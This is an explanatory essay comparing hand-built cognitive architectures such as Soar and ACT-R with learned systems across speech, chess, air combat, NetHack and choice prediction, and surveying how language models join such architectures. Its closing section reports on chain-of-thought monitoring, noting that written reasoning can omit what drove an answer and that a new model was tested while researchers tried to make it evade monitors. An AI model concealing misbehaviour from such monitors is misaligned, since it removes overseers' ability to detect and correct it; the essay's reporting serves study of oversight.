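Soar was supposed to reduce the labour by learning, and its builders tested this on R1's task. R1-Soar, which Rosenbloom, Laird, John McDermott and colleagues described in 1985, configured part of a computer order. Its basic version encoded which moves were possible but little knowledge about how to choose between them.

| Version | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Basic, without learning | 1,731 |
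| With ten more rules of expert advice, without learning | 150 |
| Basic, learning as it works | 485 |
| Basic, repeating the order after learning | 7 |

This is an impressive result for a general architecture. Search made up for missing expertise, and chunking turned its results into rules, some of which served the same purpose as rules that people had written for R1. But people still had to specify the components, the possible moves and what made a configuration acceptable. Search could not reveal, for example, how much power a new disk card from Digital used. R1-Soar also covered only about a quarter of what R1 did.

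Soar did not scale in capability because chunking stores only conclusions that Soar could already reach, which makes it faster but not better informed. Rosenbloom and colleagues themselves call chunking a caching scheme. In 1986, Tom Dietterich had already distinguished learning to use existing knowledge faster from learning something that doesn't follow from that knowledge.

Soar's chunking mechanism handles new facts awkwardly. If someone tells the program that Room 12 is locked, and Soar reasons from that sentence to a conclusion, the sentence becomes a condition of the new rule. The program will then remember that Room 12 is locked only when someone says so again. Soar's designers got around this by having the program build the statement itself from concepts it already had, using the sentence only as advice about which ones to choose. Chunking at that time left such advice out of a rule's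 conditions, so the program could use the new rule to recall the fact later without anyone repeating it.

Rosenbloom and colleagues defended the extra effort by arguing that, if a learner ought to understand a fact before storing it, Soar's method is more natural than storing the words verbatim. They also warned against judging Soar by chunking alone, because what it learns depends on the problem solving that chunking summarises, which can include advice from people or information from sensors. Both replies are fair. Later versions of Soar made the issue less important by adding separate memories for facts and experiences, although an agent still has to decide to store a general fact.

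A better reply came from outside the Soar project. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi or Go and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It received no new facts about those games either. So a program can become far more capable by working out the consequences of the information it already has.

Soar lacked AlphaZero's ability to generalise well from millions of examples. AlphaZero's network could evaluate a new position by its resemblance to others, while Soar's chunks applied only when their conditions matched exactly. Rosenbloom and colleagues conceded in 1989 that Soar was not yet a system anyone would choose to find general rules in a set of examples. This seems to be the most important of the five weaknesses, because it also explains why people had to keep supplying the concepts.

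### Too few people, or the wrong hardware?

Defenders of cognitive architectures can point out that Soar and ACT-R received far less money than companies now spend on neural networks. Laird credits Soar to dozens of researchers over some forty years. The field was also divided among dozens of small groups, each building its own memory, learning mechanism and interface to the world. Of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined, 49 were still in active development, and the full set accounted for more than 900 projects.

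But Cyc had decades of steady funding and a single plan, while Krizhevsky and two colleagues got their 2012 result with two graphics cards. The really large budgets for neural networks came afterwards, because more money kept producing better results, and production systems never gave investors the same reason to keep paying.

The defenders have a stronger argument about hardware. Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that research ideas often win a "hardware lottery" because they suit the available computers. Graphics cards happen to be very good at the arithmetic in neural networks, which is more regular than rule matching. In the 1980s Soar's developers successfully ran a parallel matcher on a machine with up to 20 processors, but failed on the Connection Machine, which had at least 16,000 small ones. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain that fully parallel matching could require an exponentially growing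 amount of memory. Better hardware for rules might have made Soar faster, but it's harder to see how it would have given Soar concepts that nobody had written. Doorenbos had also already made large rule bases practical on ordinary machines.

### What the builders say is missing

In 2022, Laird assessed Soar against fifteen abilities that he thinks a humanlike agent needs. He scored eight as "yes", five as "partial" and two as "no". The partial scores included language, learning and reasoning about its own knowledge, and Soar lacked a sense of self and a large body of common sense. Laird cautioned that researchers tend to demonstrate an ability on a few tasks and treat that as proof that the architecture has it in general. He wrote that many of the "yes" scores would drop to "partial" if judged more strictly.

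Most of all, Laird missed an agent that could start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and "bootstrap" itself into competence at many tasks. The closest attempt is Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from conversation with a teacher. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including their goals, legal moves and special terms, often from a single lesson. It has also learned errands for mobile robots. Teaching Rosie a game is surely much less work than programming one, so this is real progress in reducing the work of adding knowledge. But every new task needs another lesson, and Laird says that Rosie doesn't get very far without close guidance. In particular, it can't form new abstract concepts by itself.

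Some of these gaps were known by 1989, when Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried to make Soar learn by building a model of its environment through experiment. In 2022, Laird wrote that the architecture still lacked a way to learn to predict the environment and the effects of the agent's own actions, though individual agents had begun to do so. Rosenbloom and colleagues also noted in 1989 that a programmer chose Soar's top-level task, and that a generally intelligent system would need its own reasons for choosing one.

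### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first but later holds the systems back. Eventually a more general method overtakes them by using much more computation. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He thought search and learning were the two methods that kept improving with more computation. He also thought researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, instead of filling them with discoveries people have already made.

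TacAir-Soar and Cyc fit this account well. Within days, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that successful networks contain plenty of human design. Engineers gave image networks a structure that recognises an object wherever it appears, because learning this from scratch would have been wasteful. He also objected to the cost of the data and computation. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added that learning from data works best when data are plentiful. A self-driving car will meet dangerous situations that hardly appear in its training data, and a model of how the world works may help there.

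These objections narrow the lesson without refuting it. A few people can work out a structure once and it will help with every photograph, while a rule about one disk card helps only with that card. Human input becomes a problem when it has to grow with the system. Language models make this harder to judge because they learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake language models, which would make them another example of his lesson.

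Writing rules was the right decision for Digital, even if it was a poor route to general intelligence. The company had thousands of computers to configure in 1980 and could not wait thirty years for cheaper computation.

Soar does not fit Sutton's argument neatly, because its designers also wanted a small set of general mechanisms, and they chose search and learning. More computation let Soar search further, but only among possibilities that people had described, using concepts that people had chosen. Its learning could do little to improve those descriptions or concepts.

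Laird's group set out to test whether a little built-in knowledge could now be an advantage. They planned for a single Soar agent to learn Atari games from the pixels on the screen, starting with some general knowledge of two-dimensional games and simple instructions for each one. They predicted that it would learn orders of magnitude faster than a network relying on reinforcement learning alone. The project was still at an early stage when Laird described it in 2022.

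## How have hand-built systems fared against learned ones on the same tasks?

Learned systems overtook hand-built ones in speech recognition and chess, and a learned agent won the best-known contest in simulated air combat. Hand-written programs kept their lead for longer in NetHack, a game that requires very long chains of decisions. In contests to predict people's choices, a mixture of psychological theory and learning has done best. Few of the hand-built competitors tried to reproduce human thought, so these results are better evidence about hand-built knowledge in general than about architectures like Soar and ACT-R.

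### Speech

In 1971 DARPA began a program to make computers understand spoken sentences. It wanted a system by 1976 that could handle 1,000 words and many speakers, and misinterpret fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University built the two most accurate systems, Hearsay-II and HARPY. People wrote the grammar and pronunciations for both, so comparing them means comparing two ways of using hand-built knowledge.

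Hearsay-II divided the work among separate programs, each specializing in one area, such as syllables, words or grammar. They communicated by posting rated guesses on a shared "blackboard", and a scheduler gave priority to the most promising ones. In one run, a user asked a document database, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Hearsay-II first found a good match for "and Feldman" at the end. Its grammar allowed 100 words before that phrase. It rejected 76 of them because they didn't match the sound, and rated "Feigenbaum" highest among the rest. Hearsay-II also worked forward from "are", and joined the two halves when both included "any".

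HARPY's developers combined the grammar and pronunciations in advance into one network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through it represented an allowed sentence as a sequence of sounds. HARPY compared the speech with the network from beginning to end, keeping only the paths that scored close to the best one.

On the same task, HARPY misunderstood 5 percent of sentences and Hearsay-II 9 percent. HARPY needed only a third as much computation. Hearsay-II's developers thought HARPY did better partly because it could keep unpromising paths open for longer. But HARPY also had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, and its developers had tested and tuned it more. Hearsay-II could have used the same sound rules, so its design accounts for only part of the gap.

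Hearsay-II was easier to follow than HARPY, because a reader could see which program had made each guess and what evidence supported it. HARPY's grammar was readable, but the network built from it was much less so. Neither system was meant to model a human listener. The psychologist Allen Newell later analysed HARPY as a possible model of human speech understanding, even though its design looked less like human reasoning than Hearsay-II's did.

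Learning made the larger difference later. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of hidden states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities, which it estimates from recordings. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, also from Carnegie Mellon, used such models to recognise about 94 percent of words from unfamiliar speakers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and a simple grammar, whereas HARPY had needed about 20 training sentences from each speaker. Their scores aren't directly comparable because the tests were different. Sphinx kept something like HARPY's network and search but learned the probabilities that guided them. Neural networks later replaced most of the remaining hand-built parts.

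### Chess

In 1957 Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote a chess program that, like a human player, ignored most legal moves. It chose seven moves to examine by testing, for example, whether its king was in check or whether it could win a piece. It looked two moves ahead for each side, which gave 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions. Examining every legal move, with about 35 available each time, would have given 35⁴, or about 1.5 million. Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958 with a program organised around goals, such as king safety and control of the centre, that generated moves separately for each goal.

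These selective programs played weakly. If the best move looked bad at first, as a sacrifice often does, they might never examine it. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin gave up this kind of selection and had their program, Chess 4.0, examine every move to a fixed depth. It won that year's American computer chess championship.

Humanlike selection of moves still worked for some problems. David Wilkins's chess program PARADISE, described in 1980, used about 200 production rules to recognise patterns and form plans. It could find winning combinations up to 19 half-moves deep while examining very few positions. But it was designed for positions that contain a winning combination, and most positions in a game don't.

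IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions per second. People had designed most of the roughly 8,000 features it used to evaluate those positions. A chess player could understand many of the features individually, but no one could follow the whole calculation behind a move.

AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, then beat one of the strongest hand-built programs, Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its search was more selective, as Bernstein had wanted. The two programs ran on different hardware, so it is hard to say how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from learning.

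Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the engine's hand-written evaluation in a 2024 release. Programmers can still read the search code, but they can't read how the network evaluates a position as they could with the old formula. Researchers can recover some of what such networks represent. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read familiar chess concepts, such as whether a side could capture the queen, from AlphaZero's internal activity.

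Learning can also produce more humanlike play. Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network called Maia on chess games between ordinary players, and reported in 2020 that it correctly predicted about half of people's moves, more than Stockfish did. Maia imitates people's choices but doesn't contain a readable theory of how they make them.

### Air combat

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials ended in August 2020, when a learned agent beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Eight teams had spent less than a year building agents for close-range, one-on-one fights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) places the entries on a range from pure machine learning to expert systems, with hybrids between them.

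| Team | Result | What is known about its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heron Systems | 1st | Learned everything from flying to tactics |
| Lockheed Martin | 2nd | Learned to choose among specialised learned policies |
| PhysicsAI | 3rd | Used a training method that the organisers called novel |
| Aurora Flight Sciences | 4th | Combined learning, rules and conventional flight control |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | 6th | Learned from rewards, with advice from fighter pilots |
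| EpiSci | Out before the last day | A later agent combined learning and rules |
| Perspecta Labs | Out before the last day | No public details from the organisers |
| SoarTech | Out before the last day | No public details from the organisers |

SoarTech brought TacAir-Soar into service, but its early exit can't count as a defeat for Soar without evidence that its agent used Soar. Heron's representative told Janes, a defence publication, that some rivals had used expert systems and others hybrids, and credited Heron's win to learning the whole task. Aurora's entry allows the clearest comparison. It combined learning with rules, according to a presentation published by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2022), and lost to Heron by 17 kills to 2. But the two entries differed in many other ways, so the score doesn't show that the rules caused Aurora's loss.

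Lockheed Martin's agent was also learned, but it had more structure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how the agent switched among policies trained for different parts of a fight. An observer could see which policy was in control, but not why that policy moved the stick as it did. The agent beat PhysicsAI 13–2 and lost the final to Heron 16–4.

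The organisers wrote practice opponents in both styles. One, which they described as simulating a novice pilot, was a small hand-written program that recognised the state of a fight and chose a response, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. Another, which they described as simulating an expert, learned by playing earlier versions of itself. The Batch's *AI Versus Ace* reports that Heron's agent practised in 4 billion simulated dogfights, far more than any person could fly.

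Unlike most human pilots, Heron's agent flew at its opponent and fired very accurately from the front. In a review of its own entry, the Georgia Tech institute GTRI (2020) says the fighter pilots it interviewed had stressed getting behind an opponent and staying there. GTRI built its agent with their help and came sixth. This suggests that imitating experts can rule out a winning tactic, though GTRI's agent may have lost for other reasons.

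The simulator also favoured Heron's tactic. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had perfect information about both aircraft, which a real pilot would not have. The human pilot had to use a virtual-reality headset. Daniel Javorsek, who ran the program for DARPA, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

ALPHA, a more readable system, had already beaten an experienced pilot in 2016. It repeatedly defeated Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, in a different simulator. *Engadget* (2020) reports that ALPHA used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the enemy is close" can be partly true. According to Thales, which later owned the technology, people could mathematically verify ALPHA's decisions. ALPHA never faced Heron's agent, so nobody knows whether its readability would have come with weaker performance.

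In November 2020, DARPA chose five companies to develop agents for fights between several aircraft (DARPA, 2020). The five included Heron and three other AlphaDogfight teams, but not SoarTech. SoarTech received a separate $4.8 million contract in the same program to work on trust in combat autonomy, according to *Researchers choose SoarTech to develop artificial intelligence* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

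The agents then flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software. In the last month it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The safety pilots did not have to take over in those fights, but the Air Force didn't announce who won. The flights showed that learned agents could manoeuvre a real fighter near another aircraft within safety limits, but did not confirm the 5–0 result.

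The goal is also sometimes to train pilots rather than to win. The Batch describes a later EpiSci agent that combined learning with rules and flew a simulated enemy aircraft against a human pilot. EpiSci could restrict the agent to behaviour useful for training beginners. TacAir-Soar's developers had wanted the same kind of control.

### NetHack

NetHack is a computer game in which a player explores a randomly generated dungeon, retrieves an amulet and escapes. Death ends the game, and a winning run can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The game has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and most people rely on written advice to learn it.

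The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge was open to both hand-written and learned players, and hand-written programs took the top three places (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH was a hybrid, with a network that learned to fight and hand-written code for exploring, eating and deciding when to fight. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) gives hand-written players' lead over neural ones as more than fourfold, perhaps because it leaves out hybrids.

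AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while it is exploring, the combat strategy takes over, and if the character is badly hurt, emergency healing takes over from combat. In a fight, a formula scores 34 possible actions and picks the highest. Its rules for food are equally easy to read:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
- If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored rations.
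- If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

These rules resemble advice one player might give another, but AutoAscend is not a model of how people think. The rules also didn't make the whole program's behaviour easy to predict. Its characters often died after fainting from hunger, despite these rules.

Hand-written strategies helped because a choice in NetHack may bring a benefit only thousands of steps later. A programmer can write a rule that sends the character to Minetown, a settlement with shops and a temple, while a learning agent has to discover from its score that going there was useful. Kakao Brain trained each policy in its fully learned entry for 10 billion steps, but the entry still finished behind the leading hand-written ones.

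Even AutoAscend was far from winning. Its median score was only a little above a beginner's, whereas winning human games average nearly 7 million points. An earlier hand-written program, BotHack, had won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) explains that it relied mostly on an exploit that the developers have since removed. Some competitors kept weak characters on the safe upper levels to protect their scores, so the ranking didn't always reflect progress towards winning.

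Learned players improved after the contest, partly by copying the hand-written winner. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games and the strategy it was using at each moment, then trained networks to imitate it. Their best agent beat earlier fully neural ones but trailed AutoAscend, and larger networks and more data alone did not close the gap. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues raised the best neural score for the human Monk, one of the easier characters, from about 5,000 to over 10,000. AutoAscend's median covers all the characters, including much weaker ones, so the Monk score doesn't show that the network had overtaken AutoAscend.

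Language models did badly at first, although their training data presumably included a lot of advice about the game. When Davide Paglieri and colleagues tested several in 2024, the best got about 1.5 percent of the way through the game by their measure. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### Predicting people's choices

An ACT-R model won a section of one of the few prediction contests that included a human-modeled architecture. In the tournament, which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2010, researchers received data on how people chose between gambles and had to predict choices in new ones. Terrence Stewart, Robert West and Christian Lebiere won the section in which people chose repeatedly and saw the results. Their model stored earlier outcomes and gave more weight to those with higher activation. However, the tournament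 came before modern neural networks and large data sets.

Erev and colleagues ran another contest in 2015 and gave entrants a model called BEAST to improve on. BEAST assumes that people combine a gamble's average value with a few imagined outcomes. Suppose a person can take $3 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $32. The gamble is worth $3.20 on average, slightly more than the certain $3. But if the person imagines three outcomes, there is a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that none of them is the $32 prize. All three imagined outcomes are then worth nothing, and the person takes the $3. Without its noise and biases, BEAST would predict that only 27 percent of people gamble. The leading entries in the contest were variants of BEAST, while entries that used machine learning without psychological theory did worse.

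The data sets were small, which favoured theory. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that neural networks predicted better than the classic theories with that much data, but that the simpler theories had the advantage with less. In 2019 David Bourgin and colleagues had already combined the two approaches by training a network on choices generated by BEAST and then on a smaller number of real people's choices, which improved its predictions.

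Ori Plonsky and colleagues then combined the two approaches by feeding BEAST's predictions into gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. The hybrid, BEAST-GB, won a 2018 contest, and in 2025 they reported that it also predicted choices in the large data set better than neural networks trained on it. A reader can understand BEAST's account of a choice, but the combined trees that correct it are hard to follow. Theory therefore remained useful even with plenty of data, although the readable model alone was no longer the best predictor.

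### Comparing the contests

| Task and year | Hand-built or mixed system | Learned system | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1976 | HARPY: 5% of sentences misunderstood; Hearsay-II: 9% | None in the comparison | Hearsay-II's guesses were easier to follow than HARPY's network |
| Chess, 2018 | Stockfish: 6 wins in 1,000 games | AlphaZero: 155 wins | Stockfish's formula was readable; AlphaZero's network was not |
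| Air combat, 2020 | Aurora (mixed): 2 kills | Heron: 17 kills | Aurora's rules were presumably readable; Heron's policy was not |
| NetHack, 2021 | AutoAscend: median score of 5,300 | RAPH (mixed): about a third of that | AutoAscend's strategies were readable; RAPH's fighting network was not |
| Choices between gambles, 2018 | BEAST-GB (mixed): winner | Behind the winner | BEAST was readable; the trees added to it were much less so |

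Learned systems most clearly outperformed hand-built ones where they could practise easily and receive a clear result, as in chess and simulated dogfights. Hand-written structure helped where data were scarce or rewards came very late. Known rules helped both approaches, because a programmer can use them to search through a game's possible moves and a learning system can use them to generate practice games. In knowledge tracing for tutoring software, learned models also pulled ahead only later.

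These contests are weak evidence about human-modeled architectures because so few of those architectures took part. Besides the ACT-R model of choices, one entrant was Soar, whose agents won two of three categories in a 2006 competition for real-time strategy games, in which players manage many units at once. Wintermute, Xu and Laird explain in *SORTS* that they gave Soar the kind of information a human player would use, such as groups of units instead of every unit separately. Other software planned the units' paths and controlled their detailed movements. The wins show that this combination succeeded, but they don't show how Soar would have done against a modern learned player.

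The competitors also had unequal resources. In NetHack, entrants who trained networks could start from two ready-made ones, while entrants who wrote players by hand had to produce thousands of lines of code from scratch. But the hand-coders could draw on decades of advice from human players, which a network could not easily use.

None of these contests scored agents on readability. Judges could have paused each dogfight or game and asked observers to predict the agent's next action, first without seeing its rules or records and then with them. The difference in accuracy would have measured how much a readable design helped people predict the agent's behavior.

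## What stays legible when a language model joins a cognitive architecture?

A combined system stays mostly legible if the language model supplies facts or writes rules before the system acts. If the model makes the decisions, people can see each decision and its inputs, but not how the model chose. Researchers have built systems of all three kinds.

### The model supplies a goal

Rosie, the Soar agent that learns from conversation, needs a person to describe the goal of each new task. In *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024) had a similar agent get these descriptions from GPT-3 instead.

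Suppose the agent controls a robot tidying a simulated kitchen, and it sees a mug in the dish rack. It fills in a prompt with the task, the object and its location, and collects several likely answers, one of which might be that the mug should go in the cabinet. The agent then simulates using each answer. It checks that it can parse the sentence and see everything the sentence mentions, and that the robot can handle the objects involved. If the kitchen has no cabinet, the agent replies "No. Cannot see a cabinet" and collects new answers.

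GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the remaining goals, and the agent can ask the user to confirm it. Soar then plans the robot's movements and stores what it has learned as rules.

The researchers tested the agent on tidying a kitchen, putting away groceries and clearing an office. A simpler version, which used GPT-3's most likely answer without checking it, put 35 to 66 percent of objects where the user wanted them, depending on the task. The full version put 77 to 94 percent in the right place, but it also searched more widely for answers and used GPT-4 to choose among them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone. When a person confirmed the goals, the full version reached 100 percent, and the person needed less than half as many words as with the simpler version.

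When the researchers repeated the task, the agent completed all of it without the language model or the user. By then its behaviour depended on stored rules, which people can inspect before the robot moves. The record of the first attempt is less complete, because it can show which goal the agent adopted and which checks the goal passed, but not why GPT-3 suggested that goal.

The checks also test whether the robot can achieve a goal, but not whether anyone would want it to. "The mug is in the bin" would pass if the robot could see a bin. GPT-4 would probably choose another answer, but nobody can trace how it makes that choice either. Because the agent learns from a single attempt, it could keep throwing mugs away until somebody corrected it. The user's confirmation is therefore an important part of the design.

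Work on combining language models with cognitive architectures is still at an early stage. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) describe a Soar-controlled kitchen robot that would check a language model's answers against its own knowledge. They had tried parts of the idea in small experiments with ChatGPT, but their group had done little to connect a model to the robot's agent.

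A language model can supply a problem specification as well as a goal. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used a language model to turn an ordinary description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification that an existing reasoning system could use. People can read the specification before the system starts work.

### The model writes the rules

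In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete sets of Soar rules. Their test problems involved measuring out an amount of water by filling unmarked jugs, emptying them and pouring from one to another.

The model receives the problem in English, along with reference material on Soar and some example rules. It writes a set of rules, which Soar runs. A second call to the model, the critic, uses the error messages and the record of the run to suggest changes. The model then writes a new set, using the best rules so far as an example.

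| Problems | Basic hand-written rules | Rules by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rules by Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 easy | 100% solved | 96% | 96% |
| 25 medium | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 30 hard | 47% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 with three jugs | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| All 100 | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| Average decisions when successful | 27,019 | 14 | 16 |

The shortest solutions averaged about eight decisions, so the generated rules were fairly efficient. The hand-written rules were deliberately basic and gave Soar little guidance about which move to prefer. They failed on hard problems because the researchers stopped any run that reached 500,000 decisions. The enormous reduction in decisions is therefore relative to a nearly aimless search, and a programmer could have improved the hand-written rules too. The generated rules solved fewer problems than the hand-written ones in every group except the hard problems.

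The models couldn't write working rules unaided. They solved nothing without an example. Given one example but no feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55 percent and Qwen-Max solved 66 percent.

People can read the rules that Gemini wrote for measuring 1 litre with jugs of 7 and 9 litres. The rules predict the result of each move and reject any move that leads back to amounts the agent has already had, which a programmer would recognise as a sensible strategy. But the published rules are specific to those two sizes, so a different pair of jugs would need new rules, whereas an ordinary hand-written rule for filling a jug works for any size.

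Readers can't rely on the names of Qwen's rules. One rule, "reject empty when full", applies when a jug is empty, although its name suggests that it stops the agent from emptying a full jug. Stopping the agent from emptying an empty jug would be reasonable, but the published rule doesn't check that the empty jug is the one the agent is about to empty. It could therefore stop the agent from emptying a full jug just because the other one is empty.

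The test didn't expose this fault. The task was to measure 2 litres with jugs of 4 and 9 litres, and Qwen's rules favour filling the smaller jug. The contents then change as follows, with the 4-litre jug first:

(0, 0) → (4, 0) → (0, 4) → (4, 4) → (0, 8) → (4, 8) → (3, 9) → (3, 0) → (0, 3) → (4, 3) → (0, 7) → (4, 7) → (2, 9)

The agent empties a jug only once, at (3, 9), when neither jug is empty. The route has 13 states, which matches the reported average of 13 decisions (the researchers count the starting state as a decision). The rules pass because the faulty one does harm only in a situation that never arises in this problem.

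Once the rules are written, Soar runs them without the language model, so its decisions are as traceable as those of any other Soar program. Researchers could also translate the rules for a model checker, as they did with the air taxi copilot. The reasons for the rules are harder to recover because they are recorded only in the model's comments and the critic's suggestions, which may be wrong, as the name of Qwen's rule was.

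### The model makes the decisions

Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed dividing the work differently in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). Their design borrows a working memory, separate long-term memories and a repeated decision cycle from the older architectures. Ordinary code can run the cycle, while a language model does most of the reasoning within it.

Imagine an agent of this kind that books train tickets. A customer needs to reach a meeting by noon.

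| Step | What does it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Code searches the stored notes | "Customer dislikes changes" |
| Propose | Language model | The 8.15, direct, and the 9.40, with one change |
| Evaluate | Language model | "The 9.40 is cheaper and arrives on time" |
| Select | Code takes the option the model rated higher | The 9.40 |
| Act | Code buys the ticket if it costs less than £80 | Ticket bought for £46 |

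The log is complete and easy to read, but a reader can't tell from it why the agent booked a train with a change. The model may have given more weight to the price, taken "changes" to mean alterations to a booking, or not used the note. Fan and Lan identify the general problem that a stored note's meaning depends on how the model interprets it in a later call. A Soar rule can also use a badly chosen symbol, but a reader can find every rule that tests for it.

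The developers could delete the note and run the decision again, much as Debrief did for simulated pilots. They would need several runs with the note and several without, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Comparing the runs could show whether the note affected the choice, but not how the model interpreted it.

The spending limit works like the hand-written guard on a BDI agent, so the agent won't buy a £90 ticket, whatever the model proposes. People have to test the agent to find out which of the permitted tickets it will choose.

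The outer loop can become harder to read too. *Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) describes an agent with modules called Planner, Critic, Recaller and Dreamer. A regular signal, the "heartbeat", prompts a scheduler to choose which module to run. Su considers fixed rules too rigid for changing circumstances, so the scheduler learns from records of earlier work. A reader could see from a log that the Recaller ran before the Planner, but would have to examine what the scheduler had learned to find out why. The modules' names, like McDermott's UNDERSTAND, may also suggest abilities that the modules don't have.

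### What have newer agents kept?

Fan and Lan compared the ten older families of architecture with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems, as they stood in July 2026. They scored how fully each older mechanism appeared in modern agents, from 0 for a shared idea to 4 for a working mechanism that changes with experience. The best modern match scored 4 for six families, including Soar and ACT-R, 3 for BDI, EPIC and Sigma, and 2 for Hearsay-II.

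Modern agents often have the parts of the mechanism without the connections between them, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has reproduced the whole mechanism. In most cases, the agents' designers seem to have arrived at the parts independently.

| Older mechanism | What newer agents have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R: activation and utility | Learned policies for what to store and retrieve | A single rule connecting ease of recall, time taken and the value of the resulting action |
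| Soar: impasses and chunking | Diagnosis of errors, separate branches for recovery, learning from failure | One process that solves a specific impasse separately, returns the result and stores the conditions under which it applies |
| LIDA: items compete for a small shared workspace | A limited workspace whose contents go to every module | Learning from results which items to let in |
| EPIC and Sigma: limited resources and uncertainty | Uncertainty can prompt a request for help; budgets can limit a search | One estimate of uncertainty that follows a task through every stage and controls what the agent spends on it |

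The fifth gap is in BDI-style intentions. A sixth candidate is not a gap, because the existing system GraSP already selects skills, checks each step, makes limited repairs and replans if those repairs fail.

A language agent is less legible without this connection from Soar. When a Soar agent gets stuck, its trace records the type of impasse, and the rule it learns specifies when the solution applies. A language agent might instead save a note such as "check the date format next time". The next call to the model then determines whether the note is relevant, and nobody can tell from the note what the result will be.

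These scores are provisional, because one person assigned them and nobody had independently repeated the coding. Each score also describes the most advanced example the review found, which may be rare. Fan and Lan don't claim that the missing mechanisms would improve performance, and they warn that some may be useful for modeling people but only add overhead to software.

### Do stronger models still need the structure?

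Yuan and colleagues tested parts of their system by removing them. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the critic, 17 without the reference material on Soar, and 14 without the growing collection of examples. Gemini Flash with the full system, which let it see what went wrong and try again, solved 86 percent of the problems. The larger Gemini Pro, given one example and one attempt, solved 55 percent. They suggest that good design can matter more than model size, but because Pro couldn't retry, the comparison is weak evidence of how much a stronger model needs the same help.

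Feedback from outside the model seems especially useful. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round of review. Soar's error messages and the kitchen robot's view of the room supply information that a second call to the same model would lack.

Programming agents offer some evidence that stronger models need less special structure. In 2024 John Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, which gave GPT-4 special commands for viewing and editing code. It fixed 18 percent of a set of real software faults, compared with 11 percent for an agent with an ordinary command line. In 2025 the same group released a version of about 100 lines that used only the command line. With a newer model, it fixed about 65 percent of a different set of faults. The two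 sets aren't directly comparable, and the newer model's training data may have included some of the faults.

SWE-agent's special commands didn't come from a cognitive architecture, so these results don't show whether a mechanism like Soar's impasses would still help. To find out, researchers would need to compare agents with and without the mechanism, keeping the model, tools and budget the same, and then repeat the test with stronger models. Fan and Lan propose controlled tests of this kind but haven't run them.

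### How far can people trust the written reasoning?

When a language model makes the decisions, its written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest account of them to check. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, helped write a paper that described this text as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo. Earlier experiments had shown that the text can leave out what changed an answer.

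OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this check had weakened. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how far the model's written reasoning contains evidence of its misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the card, says OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and when researchers tried to make it evade the monitors.

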